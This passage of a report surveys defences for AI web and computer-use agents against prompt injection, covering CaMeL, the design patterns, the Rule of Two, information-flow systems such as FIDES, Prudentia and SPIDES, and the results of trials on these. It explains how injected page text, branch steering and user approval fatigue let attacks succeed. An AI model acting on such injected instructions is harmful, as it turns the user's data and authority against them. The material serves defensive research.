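CaMeL loses some utility because its planner can't see tool outputs. A normal agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to know the format in advance, so the researchers added it to every tool description.

No attack in this test succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so any benefit from adding CaMeL would have to come from stopping attacks that weren't tested.

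### Design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate decisions from untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
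|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
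| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only through labelled placeholders | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Act through any text that remains |

The first pattern is the safest and the least useful for browsing, since an agent that never sees a page can't report its contents. The last pattern mainly targets hostile text in the user's own prompt. Map-reduce suits some web research well. If an agent uses a separate model to check whether each of 50 product pages mentions a two-year guarantee, a hostile page can falsify the answer about its own product but can't alter the other 49 answers.

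Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including a booking assistant and a product recommender. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They advise building agents for narrower jobs, which is less useful to a browser company that wants to sell a general-purpose agent.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a simple test for developers. An agent without human supervision or another reliable check should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

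- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate externally

The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta because its third property includes changing things as well as sending data out. An agent that reads web pages and can delete a user's files therefore needs supervision even if it cannot contact an attacker.

Meta gives two examples of web agents. A research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, but its browser starts without the user's logins. A travel assistant knows the user's private details, so it asks before every booking or payment and opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned. An agent can also change configuration during a task, for example by browsing first and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

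Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give false answers and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Meta bases the rule on reasoning about how attacks work and reports no measured attack success rates or utility. The rule also makes little distinction between an agent that can read one calendar entry and one that can read an entire mailbox.

### Labels that follow the data

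Information-flow control is more precise. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

readers(result) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

In the travel example, the conference page is untrusted and anyone may read it. If the receipt is trusted and only the user and the user's employer may read it, then an email that combines the page and the receipt is untrusted, and only the user and the employer may read it.

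*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as placing an order, only if nothing untrusted has influenced that action. It may send data out only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision or every recipient is a permitted reader. Emailing the receipt to an address from the conference page meets neither condition, so the software asks the user.

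FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system, hides untrusted text from the planner but lets the planner read it when necessary. After reading it, the planner can no longer take consequential actions without approval. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, whose planner never receives the results of its tools.

Kolluri and colleagues note that such systems have completed up to 30 percent fewer AgentDojo tasks than unprotected agents. They consider the comparison unfair because the protected agent gets no human help, while a real agent without labels would need approval for every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asks for approval before every such action could complete 24.3 percent of tasks without needing any. Adding labels raised this to 35.5 percent, and FIDES raised it to 50.1 percent. Their agent, Prudentia, which also gives the model the rules, reached 59.1 percent.

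Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user approves an attacker's document by mistake, that document gets the same authority.

### Why browsing is harder

A tool called "send email" always sends an email, but a click can follow a link, place an order or delete an account. The software can only tell which from the content of the page, which may be hostile. A page also mixes the site's own text with reviews and advertisements, without reliably marking which is which. *Prismata* (2026), a proposed defence for web agents, argues that an attacker can manipulate the process of separating the two.

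The agent's next step may also depend on what it reads. An agent can plan "Buy the highest-rated headphones under $200" in advance, as a program that searches, sorts and buys the first result. It can't do this for "Do whatever my boss's latest email says", because the email contains the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks, that found no tasks of the second kind. Fixed test tasks need a definite goal that a program can check, though, so real requests may be more open-ended.

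### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes one program that includes a response to each case that might arise, such as a login page or an open window. A second model identifies from the screen which case applies. An average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

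The researchers say the design keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. They tested it on 109 tasks, the same number that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected version completed 31 of them (28 percent) at the first attempt and 62 (57 percent) within five. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which of the five attempts worked and that the failed ones did no harm.

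The small open-weight model UI-TARS completed 24.4 percent of all tasks without the protection. With it, the model completed 29.0 percent when given three attempts at each task, but its single-attempt results work out at about 22 percent.

The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner at every step, reached similar success rates but used 29.6 times as many.

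The guarantee is also weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An injection can't add an action to the program, but a deceptive page can make the second model misreport what is on the screen and so send the program down a branch that helps the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL's policies can't easily prevent it, because applying them requires knowing what each action means. Checks that compared several sources or models didn't reliably stop it.

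### Newer trials on websites

In November 2026, Chow and colleagues reported much better results with Baya, an agent that writes its whole program before opening the site. They compared it with ordinary agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. They measured utility on 581 WebArena tasks and took the attacks from *WASP*.

| Agent | Tasks completed (percent) | Attacks that succeeded (percent) | Time (seconds) |
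|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8 | 0 | 327 |
| Ordinary agent with browser and site commands | 66.7 | 16.2 | 87 |
| Ordinary agent with browser only | 55.1 | 25.5 | 60 |

Baya was both safer and more useful, so restriction doesn't always lower utility. But it required a lot of preparation that the table doesn't measure. The researchers built and documented a set of commands for each website by hand, for actions such as searching for a product or posting a comment. GitLab alone has 1,028 commands for other software to use, and these didn't cover all of its functions. The ordinary agent in the second row received the same documentation, so the commands alone don't explain Baya's lead over it. Baya can't visit a site that nobody has prepared, and using an AI to explore and prepare new sites would expose that AI to injections.

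Baya also took nearly four times as long as the second agent. Chow and colleagues exclude manipulated outcomes from Baya's guarantee, so a seller's text could still lead Baya to buy a counterfeit.

Microsoft's SPIDES applies information-flow control to an agent's ordinary clicks and typing. Site operators label each part of their pages as trusted or untrusted and state who may read it. SPIDES replaces untrusted text with placeholders and asks the user before any action that would break the rules. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the attacker completely controls a model's output whenever the model reads hostile text, which is far harsher than any real test of a model.

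SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67 to 86 percent of the ordinary tasks, depending on which of five models it used. With two of the models, it completed more tasks than any other system in the trial, including an unprotected agent. This was partly because the placeholders hid material that would have triggered the model provider's safety filters.

Two rival defences did less well under the same harsh assumption. SOPGuard restores the same-origin policy, the browser's separation between websites, by asking the user before the agent carries data from one site to another. Between 53 and 73 percent of attacks succeeded against it, because many did their damage without carrying data between sites. Restoring the policy would therefore not be enough to make AI browsers safe. The other defence, from *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), keeps the agent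 from seeing text written by other people. Between 5 and 7 percent of attacks succeeded against it, by supplying false data that the agent then used.

The zero for SPIDES follows from its design and depends on correct labels. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do. The comparison seems optimistic, because a wrong security label can leave private data unprotected. A site also gains little from adding labels until many of its visitors use agents that read them.

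### Everyday limits

Current web agents mostly rely on simpler protections. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists filters on inputs and outputs, careful handling of credentials, and monitoring, and calls the defences of today's agents simple and fragile. Users and companies can add limits of their own:

- **Site permissions** control which websites an agent may read or act on. They don't usually distinguish between actions on the same site. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a related point about logins, which may give an agent access without establishing what it is authorised to do there.
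- **Logged-out browsing** removes the private data and authority that most of the demonstrated attacks used. LayerX's attack, for example, needed the user's GitHub login. But a logged-out agent can't read email or change a booking.
- **Blocked domains** help against known hostile sites. They would have stopped the Comet attack only by blocking all of Reddit, because the injection was in a comment there.

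No trial in this section measured how much any of these three limits reduces attack success or utility. The closest evidence is SOPGuard's result, which suggests that rules based only on which site the data came from leave many attacks unaffected.

There is more evidence on asking the user for approval, but it is mostly about how often agents ask. On *WASP*, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action asked between 1 and 3.7 times per completed task, depending on the model and site. SPIDES asked 1.84 times per completed task. Someone who gave it ten tasks a day would see about 18 requests, nearly all of them harmless.

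Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users will approve unsafe actions. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. He also doubts that ordinary users can write good security policies. In *RedTeamCUA*, attacks on Operator succeeded about four times as often when a simulated user approved everything.

Kolluri et al. and Zverev et al. both assume a user who approves every legitimate request and rejects every malicious one, so their attack success rates of zero don't account for human error. Neither group showed the requests to real people, and Kolluri et al. leave the design of the approval screen, which an attacker might also try to manipulate, to later work.
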